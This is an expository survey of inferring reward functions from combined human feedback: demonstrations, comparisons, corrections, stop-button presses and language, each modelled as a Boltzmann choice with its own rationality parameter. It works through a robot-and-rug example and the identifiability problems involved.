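# Combining several types of human feedback, each with its own rationality parameter, to infer a reward

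## Human feedback as evidence about what a person wants

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that tries to infer what a person wants from what they do. Engineers need it where nobody can write the goal down. A chess program can train on a score of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but there is no such formula for a well-scrambled egg or a good way to cross someone's living room. The person instead gives the robot evidence by showing it how to do the task, picking the better of two attempts, pushing its arm aside, switching it off, or saying something. Researchers now often combine several of these feedback types, and a common method gives each type a separate number for how reliably the person chooses. They disagree about whether combining types reveals more about what the person wants or just adds more numbers that somebody has to assume.

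Inverse reinforcement learning is the best-established branch of the field. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which gives each course of behaviour a number, and searches for a policy that scores well. A policy gives the probability of each possible action in every situation. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an observed policy and searches for a reward function that would account for it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which describes the whole set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal.

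Inferring a reward function has an advantage over copying a person's behaviour, because a goal carries over to situations the person never demonstrated. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application of this approach. Google researchers fitted a 360-million-parameter model of what travellers value in a route to 110 million trips, and recommendations based on it improved global route quality by 16–24%.

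The examples that follow use a much smaller routing problem. A household robot has to cross a room with a rug in the middle, and it can go round the rug, cut over the corner, or drive straight across. The problem comes from a grid world in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), where the reward function has three weights, for keeping off the rug, not getting it dirty, and reaching the goal. The person may compare two routes, demonstrate one, nudge the robot off its path, stop it, or say "Avoid the rug". Jeon and colleagues treat each of these as a choice from a set of options.

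Suppose the person takes the controls and drives the robot straight across the rug. They may not care about the rug, or they may care a good deal but have been in a hurry, misjudged the turn, or taken the path they always walk themselves. The behaviour is the same in every case, and an observer can't directly see either the person's reward function or the process that turned it into movement. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this process a planner, a function that maps a reward function to a policy and includes all the person's errors and biases. A planner–reward decomposition is then a pair of a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π, where π is the observed policy.

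### One number for how well a person chooses

Most reward learning assumes a planner of one particular shape, the Boltzmann choice. The probability that the person picks option c is proportional to the exponential of its reward times a number β:

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), with the sum running over every option c′ in the choice set.

The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows towards infinity, the probability that they pick the best option approaches 1. Suppose the route round the rug is worth 2 to the person, the corner 1, and straight across 0. The reward gap between the first and the last is then 2. With two options the formula reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−β · gap)), so the person chooses the route round the rug over straight across 88% of the time at β = 1, but only 55% of the time at β = 0.1. This two-option case is the Bradley–Terry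 model. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) describes it as the standard way to turn human comparisons into a reward model for language models.

A demonstration works the same way with a longer list of options, since the person could have shown any of the three routes:

| Route | Reward | Chance of a demonstration at β = 1 | Chance at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round the rug | 2 | 67% | 37% |
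| Over the corner | 1 | 24% | 33% |
| Straight across | 0 | 9% | 30% |

Several arguments lead to the exponential formula, and β means something different in each. Economists, in a tradition that Rawat and Rust trace to Daniel McFadden's 1973 work, assume that a person maximises reward exactly, but that part of the reward comes from passing circumstances the observer cannot see. If those hidden parts follow a particular bell-like distribution (the type 1 extreme value distribution), the choices look Boltzmann to the observer, and β is one over the spread of the hidden parts. Jeon and colleagues instead assume a person who settles for good enough. Among all the ways of choosing that fall short of the best reward by a fixed amount on average, the Boltzmann choice is the most random, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β. A low β can therefore reflect either carelessness or considerations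 the observer left out of the reward, and the observer can't tell which from the choice frequencies.

Noise can make a person's comparisons more informative. If the person always picked the better route, their comparisons would only rank the three routes. With Boltzmann noise, the frequency of each choice also shows the size of the gap in reward. At β = 1, the person prefers the route round the rug to the corner 73% of the time and to the straight crossing 88% of the time, which implies that the reward gap in the second comparison is twice that in the first. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that, with unlimited data, noisy comparisons at a given β leave less ambiguity about the reward than noiseless ones. They add that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise,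 and that human demonstrations are rarely either optimal or Boltzmann.

The lower β is, the more answers are needed to learn what a person prefers. Xing shows that telling which of two options is better takes on the order of 1/(β²δ²) answers when the gap between them is δ, so for small gaps, cutting β to a tenth multiplies the number of answers by a hundred. β need not be a fixed trait of the person. Xing writes the log-odds of a choice as β times the gap plus a default tendency, and lets β change from question to question. An even split between two options may mean that they are about equally good, or that one is much better for a reason few people notice in the time they have. In a set of perceptual comparisons that Xing analyses, the slope relating answers to the true difference, which corresponds to β in the formula, varies sixfold across evaluators.

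### Three ambiguities, and which of them more data can cure

The mildest ambiguity is one of units. Double all three route rewards, or add 5 to each, and the routes keep their order, with the one round the rug still the best. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to counting a reward in dollars or in cents and call it representational. They prove that for a person who always acts optimally, rescaling by a positive number and shifting by a constant never change behaviour in any environment. No amount of data can remove this ambiguity, and for most purposes nobody needs it removed. Skalse and colleagues give the exact test: an ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in that use. A robot that only has to pick the best route passes. (The constant has to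 go on each whole route. Adding 5 to every step would favour the long way round.)

Rescaling the reward is less harmless when β is unknown. The Boltzmann formula contains only the product of β and the reward, so doubling the reward and halving β gives identical choices. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) points out that a highly rational agent with low stakes therefore looks exactly like an erratic one with high stakes. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) requires the reward weights to be non-negative and to sum to one, after which sufficiently varied comparisons determine both the weights and the noise level. But this requirement is a convention about units. If two people have the same priorities and one cares twice as much about all of them, it gives both the same weights and attributes the difference to β.

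A more serious ambiguity comes from having too little evidence. If the person prefers the route round the rug to the route across it, that is evidence against every reward function on which driving over the rug is good. But as Jeon and colleagues point out, both routes end at the goal, so the comparison doesn't constrain the weight on reaching it. Sequential behaviour can be ambiguous in subtler ways. Suppose we add a bonus to the reward for arriving at each place and subtract the same bonus for leaving it, accounting for discounting and computing each bonus from where an action usually leads. The bonuses cancel, so the person's policy stays the same. Rawat and Rust show that if someone then changes where actions lead, the bonuses no longer cancel, and a reward function that perfectly fitted the old behaviour mispredicts the new behaviour. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui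 and Mai, 2026) makes the same point about real roads, where a reward that reproduces today's trips may not predict what drivers would do after a new toll or a closure.

More data can reduce this ambiguity if it is of a different kind, such as data from another room or another pair of routes. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity experimental. They show that an experimenter who can set up any environment on a fixed set of states needs only a small, logarithmic number of environments to learn an optimal agent's reward function up to a choice of units. For agents with Boltzmann-like noise of a known level, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that two environments typically suffice to determine the reward up to an added constant, if they differ enough in where actions lead or in how heavily the agent discounts the future. The scale of the reward is also determined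 because the noise level is assumed to be known.

Both results about environments assume that the person's planner, the rule they choose by, is known. It is optimal in one case and noisy in a specified way in the other. If the planner is unknown, watching the person in more environments may not help, because the same habit or blind spot can affect their choices in each one. Armstrong and Mindermann add this ambiguity to Amin and Singh's list as a separate and worse kind, and prove that for any reward function, some planner turns it into the observed behaviour. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an essay by Armstrong, describes an agent that presses one of two buttons and changes to the other whenever an outsider presses a switch. One could say that the agent wants the first button and the switch throws it off course, that it wants the second and the switch sets it right, or that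 the switch changes what it wants. Because the agent's program contains nothing else, no further observation would decide between these interpretations.

Assuming Boltzmann rationality avoids this problem by reducing the immense space of possible planners to a single number, the rationality parameter. That simplicity is a large part of the assumption's appeal, but it also makes the inferred reward depend heavily on how the number is obtained.

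### What still fits the data

A researcher can infer a set of reward functions rather than a single best fit. The feasible reward set contains every reward function that fits the data for at least one allowed setting of the other parameters. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, define it for two kinds of demonstrator. If the demonstrator is optimal, the set contains each reward function under which no other policy would earn more than the observed one. If the demonstrator may be suboptimal, the set contains each reward function under which the gap between the observed policy and the best one lies within a stated range. Widening that range assumes less about the demonstrator and can only add reward functions to the set.

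A finite record of Boltzmann choices makes some reward functions improbable but excludes none, so the set of compatible reward functions has a sharp boundary only with unlimited data, when the true choice frequencies are known, or in the limit of infinite β, when each choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option is at least as good as the others. With unlimited data, suppose the person chooses the route round the rug exactly as often as a gap of 2 at β = 1 would produce, about 88% of the time. Then β times the gap equals 2. If β is known to be 1, the gap is 2. If β could lie anywhere from 0.5 to 4, so could the gap. If β could be any positive number, so could the gap, and the choices show only that the person prefers the route round the rug. Without the Boltzmann assumption, they don't show even that, since a planner that usually picks the worse route fits the same 88% with the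 preference reversed.

If the Boltzmann form holds, every pair of β and reward gap whose product is 2 fits the person's choices equally well. More comparisons of the same two routes make the estimate of that product more precise, but they don't show which pair is correct.

Adding a second type of feedback seems like the natural solution, and current work relies on it. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) models demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops as Boltzmann choices under one set of reward weights. In a grid world in *MAVRL* (2026), ratings located the goal but provided little information about the area around it, while stops identified the bad regions but gave little guidance beyond avoiding them. The number of rationality parameters also grows, and *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) assigns separate ones even to two batches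 of demonstrations, one from before and one from after the robot directed the person's attention to features they had neglected.

In the rug example, suppose the person also has a stop button and presses it on 55% of the occasions when the robot sets off straight across the rug. By the same arithmetic, the β for stops times the reward gap between standing still and crossing the rug equals 0.2. This equation adds a new β and a new gap, but the gap isn't independent because it depends on the same three weights as the comparisons. Does sharing a reward function constrain the two feedback types enough to shrink the set of planner–reward decompositions, or does the second type only add its own β?

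## How demonstrations, comparisons, corrections, stops and language are modelled as choices

A reward function scores only what the robot does, so neither a sentence nor a press of the stop button has a reward of its own. Jeon and colleagues deal with this in two steps. First they list the options the person had, which is the choice set. Then they say which robot behaviour each option stands for. This second step is the grounding function, written ψ, and it lets the Boltzmann formula apply to any kind of feedback:

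P(c) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

If an option could stand for several behaviours, r(ψ(c)) is their average reward. Researchers start from this formula whether they expect combined feedback to narrow down the reward, want every β measured first, or doubt that any amount of feedback can separate what people want from the errors they make.

The rug example needs one more behaviour, standing still on the bare floor. Suppose the person values this at 1, because the rug stays clean but the robot never reaches the goal. Reaching the goal then adds 1, crossing the rug subtracts 2 and clipping its corner subtracts 1. The routes have the same rewards as before: 2 for going round the rug, 1 for clipping the corner and 0 for going straight across.

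| Feedback type | Choice set | What an option stands for | Example | Chance at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two routes on show | The route itself | Picks the route round the rug over straight across | 88% |
| Demonstration | Every route the person could have driven | The route itself | Drives round the rug | 67% |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The planned route, bent by the push | Pushes the robot off its straight path and round the rug | 67% |
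| Stop | Press the button or leave it alone | Halting here, or carrying on | Presses it as the robot is about to cross the rug | 73% |
| Language | Every instruction the person might have given | The average of all behaviours that obey it | Says "Avoid the rug" | 45% |

### Comparisons and demonstrations

Comparisons are the simplest case, because the robot shows the person both options. If the person is perfectly rational and the reward is a weighted sum of features, each answer rules out all the weights on one side of a hyperplane.

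The formula assumes that a person giving a demonstration considered every possible route and chose well among them, even though nobody showed them a list. Much of what we learn from a demonstration comes from the routes they didn't take. Adding standing still as a fourth option lowers the chance of demonstrating the route round the rug from 67% to 53%, but the demonstration now also counts as evidence that the goal is worth reaching. Choosing among the three routes alone gives no such evidence, because all three end at the goal. Jeon and colleagues note that the engineer may specify an implicit choice set wrongly, because nobody observes it.

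The set of possible routes can also be too large to use, because the formula's denominator sums over all of them and outside small grid worlds there may be infinitely many. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) replaces that sum with a shorter one by modelling the person as preferring their demonstration to the routes the robot has produced in training. This version also accepts rankings and examples of what not to do, which a single choice of a best option can't express. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* instead breaks a demonstration into steps. At each step the person chooses one action, and the formula scores it by the reward it leads to from then on. Because these models define the person's choice differently, a β of 1 doesn't mean the same thing in each.

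### Corrections

Suppose the robot sets off straight across and the person pushes it sideways. The choice set contains every push they could have given at that moment, including none. A push moves the robot at one instant only, so the grounding has to work out what it implies for the rest of the journey. Jeon and colleagues take the route closest to the original that keeps the same start and end and passes through the new position:

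ψ(Δq) = ξ_R + A⁻¹Δq

Here ξ_R is the planned route, Δq is the push, padded with terms that hold the two ends of the route in place, and A is a matrix that determines how smoothly the push spreads to earlier and later parts of the route. If the robot goes straight across when it isn't pushed, over the corner after a light push and round it after a firm one, the probabilities are the same as for the three demonstrations. Every bent route still ends at the goal, so a correction gives no evidence of the goal's value.

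Some researchers use a shorter choice set. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching* treats a correction as a comparison between two routes, the corrected one and the original. The firm push then has a probability of 88% at β = 1, compared with 67% when the light push is also an option. The shorter set also loses the evidence that the person prefers going round the rug to clipping its corner.

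### Stops

The model of the stop comes from a game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that proposes an action and waits. The person either switches it off, for a payoff of 0, or lets it go ahead, for a payoff U that the robot doesn't know. A rational person switches it off exactly when U is negative. The press therefore carries information about U, unlike a bolt of lightning that happens to cut the power. (The symbol β runs the other way in their formula, where 0 means a rational person and infinity one who presses at random.)

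Jeon and colleagues extend the game to a robot already on its way. Pressing the button stands for the route so far followed by standing on that spot for the rest of the allotted time, and leaving it alone stands for the whole planned route. Both options share the route so far. If reward adds up over time, that shared part cancels:

P(stop) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [r(halt here) − r(carry on)]))

A stop is therefore evidence only that halting here is better than carrying on. It provides no information about whether the robot's path so far was good or which other route would be better. At β = 1, the person stops a robot that is about to cross the rug 73% of the time, one heading for the corner 50% of the time, and one going round the rug 27% of the time. At β = 0.2, the stop rate for the robot about to cross the rug falls to 55%, as in the earlier example.

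The grounding can mislead when the person reacts late. If the robot is already in the middle of the rug, pressing the button is modelled as choosing for the robot to stay there until time runs out. Under a reward that penalizes every second on the rug, staying is worse than finishing the crossing. The formula therefore treats the stop as either a mistake or a sign that the rug doesn't matter much, when the person probably meant to get the robot off it.

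Not pressing the stop button is also a choice. If the person was watching, each uninterrupted crossing is weak evidence that they preferred to let the robot continue.

### Language

An instruction such as "Avoid the rug" stands for all the behaviours that obey it, each equally likely. In the example, these are going round the rug, worth 2, and standing still, worth 1, so the instruction is worth their average, 1.5. Suppose the person could also have said "Stay where you are", worth 1, or "Go to the goal", which allows all three behaviours and is also worth 1 on average. At β = 1, they would say "Avoid the rug" 45% of the time.

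A robot that takes "Avoid the rug" literally might not move, since staying still obeys the instruction. Treating the sentence as a choice gives the robot a reason to move. Suppose that for a second person, reaching the goal subtracts 1 from the reward instead of adding 1. For them, "Avoid the rug" averages 0.5 and "Stay where you are" is still worth 1, so they choose the first 35% of the time. If the robot initially thinks the two kinds of person are equally likely, hearing "Avoid the rug" raises the probability that the speaker wants it to reach the goal to 56%. At β = 3 the figure is 79%, because the robot can infer more about people's unstated preferences when they choose their words more reliably.

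Linguists call this pragmatic reading, and Jeon and colleagues point out that their formula for language is the same as a standard model of it, rational speech acts. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) illustrate that model with an example in which Alice says she ate some of the cookies. Bob concludes that she didn't eat them all, because she would have said so if she had. In their own version, the speaker chooses words that will lead a listener to act well, and the listener infers the reward from those words. One β applies to the speaker's choice of words and another to the listener's choice of actions. Because varying both made them hard to identify, Sumers and colleagues fixed the listener's β at 3 and varied only the speaker's.

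### Why the formula is exponential

All five likelihoods rest on the same exponential rule, which Jeon and colleagues derive from a person who settles for good enough, an idea of Herbert Simon's. The person's average reward falls short of the best available by an amount ε:

Σ P(c) · r(c) = r_max − ε

Many patterns of choice satisfy this equation. Jeon and colleagues take the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ P(c) log P(c), because any other would build in an assumption beyond the shortfall itself. To find it, attach a multiplier β to the equation above and another, λ, to the requirement that the probabilities sum to one, then set the derivative for each option to zero:

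−log P(c) − 1 + β · r(c) + λ = 0

Solving for P(c) gives a constant times exp(β · r(c)), which is the Boltzmann choice. The rationality parameter β is the multiplier on the reward equation.

Each ε corresponds to exactly one β because the shortfall shrinks as β rises. Raising β increases the average reward at a rate equal to the variance of the rewards the person obtains. For the three routes, ε is 1 at β = 0, about 0.42 at β = 1 and about 0.05 at β = 3. A shortfall greater than 1 would require a negative β, which describes a person who does worse than chance. At the limit of 2, the person always drives straight across.

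This correspondence holds only within a given choice set. Someone who tolerates an average shortfall of 0.42 has a β of 1 when choosing among three routes to demonstrate, but about 0.66 when comparing only the best route with the worst. This is a reason to give each feedback type its own β, even if the person is equally careful throughout. The derivation shows what to assume about someone when only their average shortfall is known, which is not evidence that people actually choose this way.

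### Putting the observations together

To combine feedback, Jeon and colleagues multiply the likelihoods. For n observations c₁ to cₙ, of any mixture of types,

P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = Π exp(βᵢ · r(ψᵢ(cᵢ))) / Σ exp(βᵢ · r(ψᵢ(c)))

where each sum runs over the choice set of that observation. The reward r is the same throughout, while the choice set, the grounding and β all carry the index i. As written, every observation could have its own β, but that would leave as many unknown parameters as there are data points. Brown and colleagues suggest using one value for all feedback of the same type from the same source, such as two comparisons by one person.

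The βs determine how much each observation counts. Suppose the person has preferred the route round the rug to the one straight across, and has also stopped the robot as it was about to cross. An observer starts with even odds between the reward used so far and one on which the rug doesn't matter and all three routes are worth 2. After the comparison alone, at β = 1, the observer gives the first reward a probability of 64%. Adding the stop raises this to 68% if the β for stops is 0.2, and to 83% if it is 1. The person did the same thing in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the observer's assumption about how reliably people press stop buttons.

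Jeon and colleagues test combinations of feedback types in two experiments. In the first, a robot arm has to move efficiently while keeping suitable distances from a table and a person. They start with 1,371 candidate settings of the three reward weights. A designer supplies a proxy reward, a hand-written reward function that gives good behaviour in two training scenes. Many candidates fit it, but some behave badly in two new scenes. After one improved route and one comparison are added as feedback, every remaining candidate produces the right motion in all four scenes.

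The second experiment uses eight grid worlds, four for learning and four for testing, and averages over 50 true rewards. At each of ten steps, an algorithm asks for whichever demonstration or comparison should leave the fewest candidate rewards. Demonstrations ruled out the most at first, and comparisons were better for fine-tuning later. Using both left fewer candidates and gave lower losses in the test worlds than demonstrations alone, and took fewer steps than comparisons alone.

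These results show that different feedback types can rule out different rewards. They don't test the product formula with its separate βs, because both experiments treat feedback as hard constraints, which amounts to setting every β to infinity. The feedback also follows from a reward fixed in advance, so neither experiment involves human error.

Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the observations are independent given the reward, so once we know what the person wants, one piece of feedback shouldn't help us predict the next. This assumption fails when someone is tired or in a hurry, because their errors cluster, and when someone needs more than one push to fix a problem.

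*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) tested the second case with two robot arms carrying a full bag of groceries to the wrong place. People could push only one arm at a time. Moving the first arm towards the right spot stretched or squeezed the bag, and moving the second restored its shape. Read on its own, the first push looks like evidence that the bag's shape doesn't matter. With nine participants and three candidate rewards, a method that treated the pushes as independent picked the right reward 31% of the time, about as often as guessing. A method that compared only the final path with the original one was right 53% of the time, and a method that read the pushes as a planned sequence was right 82% of the time. The sample is small, but the failure of the independent reading doesn't seem to be due to chance, because the probability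 it gave the right reward sometimes started high and fell as more corrections came in.

### What each type needs besides β

The sequence model that worked for Li and colleagues has more constants to set. Two control the size and shape of the bend that each push makes in the path, a third sets how quickly earlier corrections lose importance, and a fourth sets how much people dislike the effort of pushing. The fourth matters because someone who stops pushing may be satisfied or may just be tired of pushing.

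Modelling a stop requires a time horizon, because the stop is grounded as the robot standing still until the time is up. Modelling language requires a list of things the person might have said and a rule for which behaviours obey each of them. Jeon and colleagues also fit praise and punishment into their framework, using a grounding that involves a route nobody may ever see. People tend to punish a robot for doing worse than they expected, so punishment is grounded in the route they expected.

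The recipe gives some types of feedback a choice set and a grounding but no usable likelihood. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) models a rating as a choice among scores for one route, where every score stands for that same route. All the options then have equal reward, so the Boltzmann formula makes every score equally likely whatever the person wants. Ratings need a different likelihood, and *MAVRL* uses one designed for ordered categories.

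A second feedback type therefore adds a choice set and a grounding as well as another β. Engineers can fit β to data, but they usually write the other two by hand, and any mistakes in them distort the fitted β. Suppose an engineer lists the straight crossing as ten paths a centimetre apart. At β = 1, the predicted chance of a demonstration round the rug falls from 67% to 37%. If the person actually goes round 67% of the time, the fitted β rises to about 1.7, although the person is no more careful than before.

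Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, looked for this effect in people. They showed participants a grid with an obstacle in the middle and two equally short ways past it, and 47.5% chose the left. Another group saw the same grid with two more routes on the right, similar to the one already there. The Boltzmann formula predicted that the share going left would fall to 23%, but it fell only to 41%. An alternative model that gives less weight to routes with many near-copies predicted no fall, and the data were consistent with it. Only 37 people saw the extra routes, but the difference between their choices and the Boltzmann prediction was statistically significant.

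### When the choice set is wrong

An engineer can also list options that the person never considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping made it the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes they also saw a cheaper, larger packet infers that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. The same mistake can happen with the stop button if the robot treats leaving it alone as a choice when the person was out of the room and couldn't press it.

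Freedman and colleagues sort these errors by how the assumed choice set relates to the real one, and by whether the best option was open to the person. They simulated 24 cases of each kind in grid worlds containing lava and a goal. The simulated person always gave the best demonstration available to them. The loss in the table is how much less true reward the robot earned than one that knew the real choice set, so a negative number means the error helped.

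| Assumed choice set | Was the best option open to the person? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds unreal options | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds unreal options | No | 0.23 |
| Does both | No | 2.06 |

The first two rows mirror each other because, if the person would give the same demonstration from either set, swapping the real set with the assumed one exactly reverses the loss. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss is zero when each pairing of real and assumed sets is as likely as its reverse. Still, leaving real options out of the assumed set tended to make the robot overconfident, and adding unreal ones tended to make it underconfident.

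The losses in the last row are far worse than in the others, reaching 24.7, because the robot can learn the opposite of what the person wants. In the rug example, suppose furniture blocks both the way round and the corner. The person can then drive the robot only straight across the rug or along its whole length, and chooses straight across to spare the rug. An observer who assumes the usual three routes were available sees the person pick the worst of them. At β = 1, that choice has a probability of 9% if the person dislikes driving over the rug and 67% if their ranking of the routes is reversed, so the observer concludes that they like driving over it.

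Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed choice set, since this makes the worst kind of error less likely. That seems sensible, but large sets also tend to contain many near-identical options, which distort the Boltzmann formula, as Bobu and colleagues found. A large set also doesn't help when people habitually overlook some options. In another simulation, the person considered only demonstrations that ended at the goal, and so never thought of a route that avoided the lava by stopping elsewhere. The robot's set included that route, so the robot inferred that the person had rejected it, learned a badly wrong reward and lost 0.67.

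Economists who study shoppers have the same difficulty. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) observes that the basic method of inferring preferences from choices fails when nobody knows what people were choosing from. In *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2019) recover both choice sets and preferences from repeated purchases by the same households, provided that there are few possible choice sets or the record is long enough. In data on breakfast cereal, they found that ignoring unobserved choice sets could bias the estimated preferences. A household robot could also collect a long record of one person's choices, but it would need that person's choice sets to follow a similarly simple pattern.

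### Choosing to stop rather than correct

When a robot accepts several types of feedback, the person also chooses which type to give, which Jeon and colleagues call the meta-choice. If the person has only a stop button, pressing it shows only that they prefer halting to carrying on. If they could also have pushed the robot onto a better route but pressed the button instead, perhaps no push would have helped. The product formula ignores this because it takes the type of each piece of feedback as given. That is reasonable when the robot asks for a comparison and gets one. When the person is free to choose, the probability of a stop depends on which corrections were possible, but the stop's likelihood includes only two options, halting and carrying on.

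Jeon and colleagues therefore add a first stage. The person picks feedback type i with probability

P(type i) = exp(β₀ · Vᵢ) / Σ exp(β₀ · Vⱼ)

where Vᵢ is the average reward they would get by using that type with their usual reliability, and β₀ describes how well they choose between types. They then choose within the type as before.

Suppose the robot is about to cross the rug and every β is 1. For a person who wants it to arrive, corrections are worth 1.58 on average and the stop button 0.73, so they choose the button 30% of the time. For the second person from the language example, who would rather it didn't arrive, corrections are worth −0.42 on average and the button 0.86, so they choose the button 78% of the time. Under the stop formula alone, a press is evidence for the second person over the first by 1.3 to 1. Including the fact that the person chose the button over a correction raises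 this to 3.4 to 1.

Jeon and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with lava. When every possible correction led through lava, a stop made the robot more confident that lava was bad. When a correction could avoid the lava, a person's choice to correct the robot rather than stop it was evidence that they cared about reaching the goal. This robot's advantage over one that ignored the meta-choice grew with β₀.

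Sumers and colleagues have evidence that the type of feedback people choose is itself informative. They asked 99 participants to advise tourists picking mushrooms, either by naming a mushroom to pick or by describing a feature, such as a colour, as good or bad. People mostly gave instructions when the tourist would visit only one patch, and descriptions when the tourist would visit more. A listener that used the type of advice to infer how far ahead the speaker was thinking earned an average of 0.94 on future patches, against 0.79 for one that took the words literally. It also slightly outperformed a listener that knew how many patches the tourist would visit, apparently because people didn't follow the theory exactly.

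People may also choose a feedback type for reasons unrelated to the reward. Pushing a heavy robot takes more effort than pressing a button, so a person may choose a stop over a correction only because they are tired. Jeon and colleagues mention effort as a possible extension of their model. They also tested what happens when the robot has the wrong β₀. If the simulated person chose between types at random and the robot assumed they chose carefully, its beliefs were badly wrong and its losses were high. If the person was at least moderately careful, errors in β₀ distorted its beliefs much less. They recommend dropping the meta-choice from the model when people are poor at it, which requires a way to measure how well people choose. With two feedback types, the model has three rationality parameters, one for each type and one for the choice between them.

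## The case that combining feedback types narrows the possible rewards

Researchers who favour combining feedback types accept the extra rationality parameters because every type depends on the same reward function. A person who shows a robot a route, pushes its arm and presses its stop button wants the same things each time. The inferred reward function has to fit all of this behaviour, and one that fits the demonstrations may not fit the stops.

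Jeon and colleagues take this idea furthest, arguing that people constantly reveal what they want, often without meaning to. A neat row of shoes by the front door is evidence that somebody cares about tidiness, and a spotless carpet beside a paved path suggests that the household avoids walking on the carpet. They want a robot to learn from any demonstrations it sees during training, any corrections it receives once it is at work, and any decision to switch it off. Different types of feedback also tend to be informative about different things. In the grid world of *MAVRL*, demonstrations settled the reward along the demonstrated paths but left much of the map uncertain, whereas comparisons covered more of the map but could overrate places that many routes pass through.

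In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) give each piece of feedback its own feasible reward set. The feasible reward set for several pieces is the overlap of their individual sets, so it can't be larger than any of them. The paper also describes a cautious robot that works out the worst loss each plan could cause under any reward function in the set, then picks the plan whose worst loss is smallest. New feedback can only remove reward functions from the set, so the worst-case loss of the chosen plan may fall but can't rise. All of this depends on the true reward function belonging to every set.

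### Each choice as a half-space

The overlap is easiest to picture when the person chooses perfectly and the reward is a weighted sum of features. Take r = w · Φ, where Φ lists the features of a route, such as how much rug it covers, and w lists the weights. At infinite β, a person who chooses a over b rules out all weights except those with

w · (Φ(a) − Φ(b)) ≥ 0

These weights fill a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. A choice from n options gives n − 1 half-spaces, one for each option the person turned down, and the feasible reward set is the region where they all overlap. Stops, pushes and demonstrations all give inequalities of this kind, so an observer can list them together.

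Two weights are enough for the rug example. Let g be the value of reaching the goal and c the penalty for each square of rug crossed. Going round the rug scores g, clipping the corner crosses one square and scores g − c, going straight across crosses two and scores g − 2c, and standing still scores 0. With g = 1 and c = 1, each reward is 1 less than before.

| What the person does | What it implies | Share of possible directions left |
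|---|---|---|
| Prefers the route round the rug to straight across | c ≥ 0 | 50% |
| Stops the robot as it is about to go straight across | g ≤ 2c | 50% |
| Both | c ≥ 0 and g ≤ 2c | 43% |
| Both, and lets the robot go round the rug undisturbed | c ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ g ≤ 2c | 18% |

The last column measures directions in the plane of g and c, because doubling both weights makes no difference to any choice.

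Now suppose the robot could also reach the goal by driving along the whole length of the rug, over four squares. Neither observation alone is enough to tell whether the person would rather it stood still. The comparison is consistent with g = 10 and c = 1, and someone with those weights would accept the long drive. The stop is consistent with g = −3 and c = −1. Someone with those weights enjoys seeing the robot on the rug but would rather it never arrived, so they would stop it before a two-square crossing but welcome a four-square one. Together, the observations imply that c is at least 0 and g is at most 2c. Then g − 4c is at most −2c, which is at most 0, so standing still is at least as good as the long drive. Every pair of weights that favours the long drive therefore conflicts with at least one of the two observations.

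Similarly, in Jeon and colleagues' robot-arm experiment, the designer's proxy reward did not rule out weights that sacrificed a lot of efficiency to keep the arm close to the table, but the improved route did.

### What unlimited data leaves open

The set of possible rewards can shrink because there is more data, whatever its type. Skalse and colleagues separate the effect of the type of data from the effect of the amount by asking what each data source would leave open with unlimited data. They treat a source as a function that takes a reward function and returns the data it would produce, such as a complete set of choice frequencies. Reward functions that produce the same data form a group, and no further data from that source can distinguish them. One source is less ambiguous than another if it divides the reward functions into finer groups, each contained in one of the other source's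 groups.

Each source in the table below leaves open every reward that the sources above it leave open, and more. The table assumes one environment and, for the noisy sources, Boltzmann choices with a known β.

| Data source | What it adds to the ambiguity |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of route | Only the rewards of moves that can't happen |
| Noisy comparisons of whole routes | Whether reward comes earlier or later along a route, and the rewards of places the robot can't reach |
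| Noisy demonstrations | How an action's average reward divides among its possible results |
| Optimal demonstrations | Any change that keeps the same actions best |

Noisy comparisons of short stretches reveal so much because they can compare a single move with doing nothing. Demonstrations reveal less because the person must choose an action before knowing how it will turn out. If a sharp turn sometimes makes the robot skid onto the rug, the person's driving depends only on the average value of turning. Raising the reward for a clean turn and lowering it for a skid, so that the average stays the same, would not change their driving.

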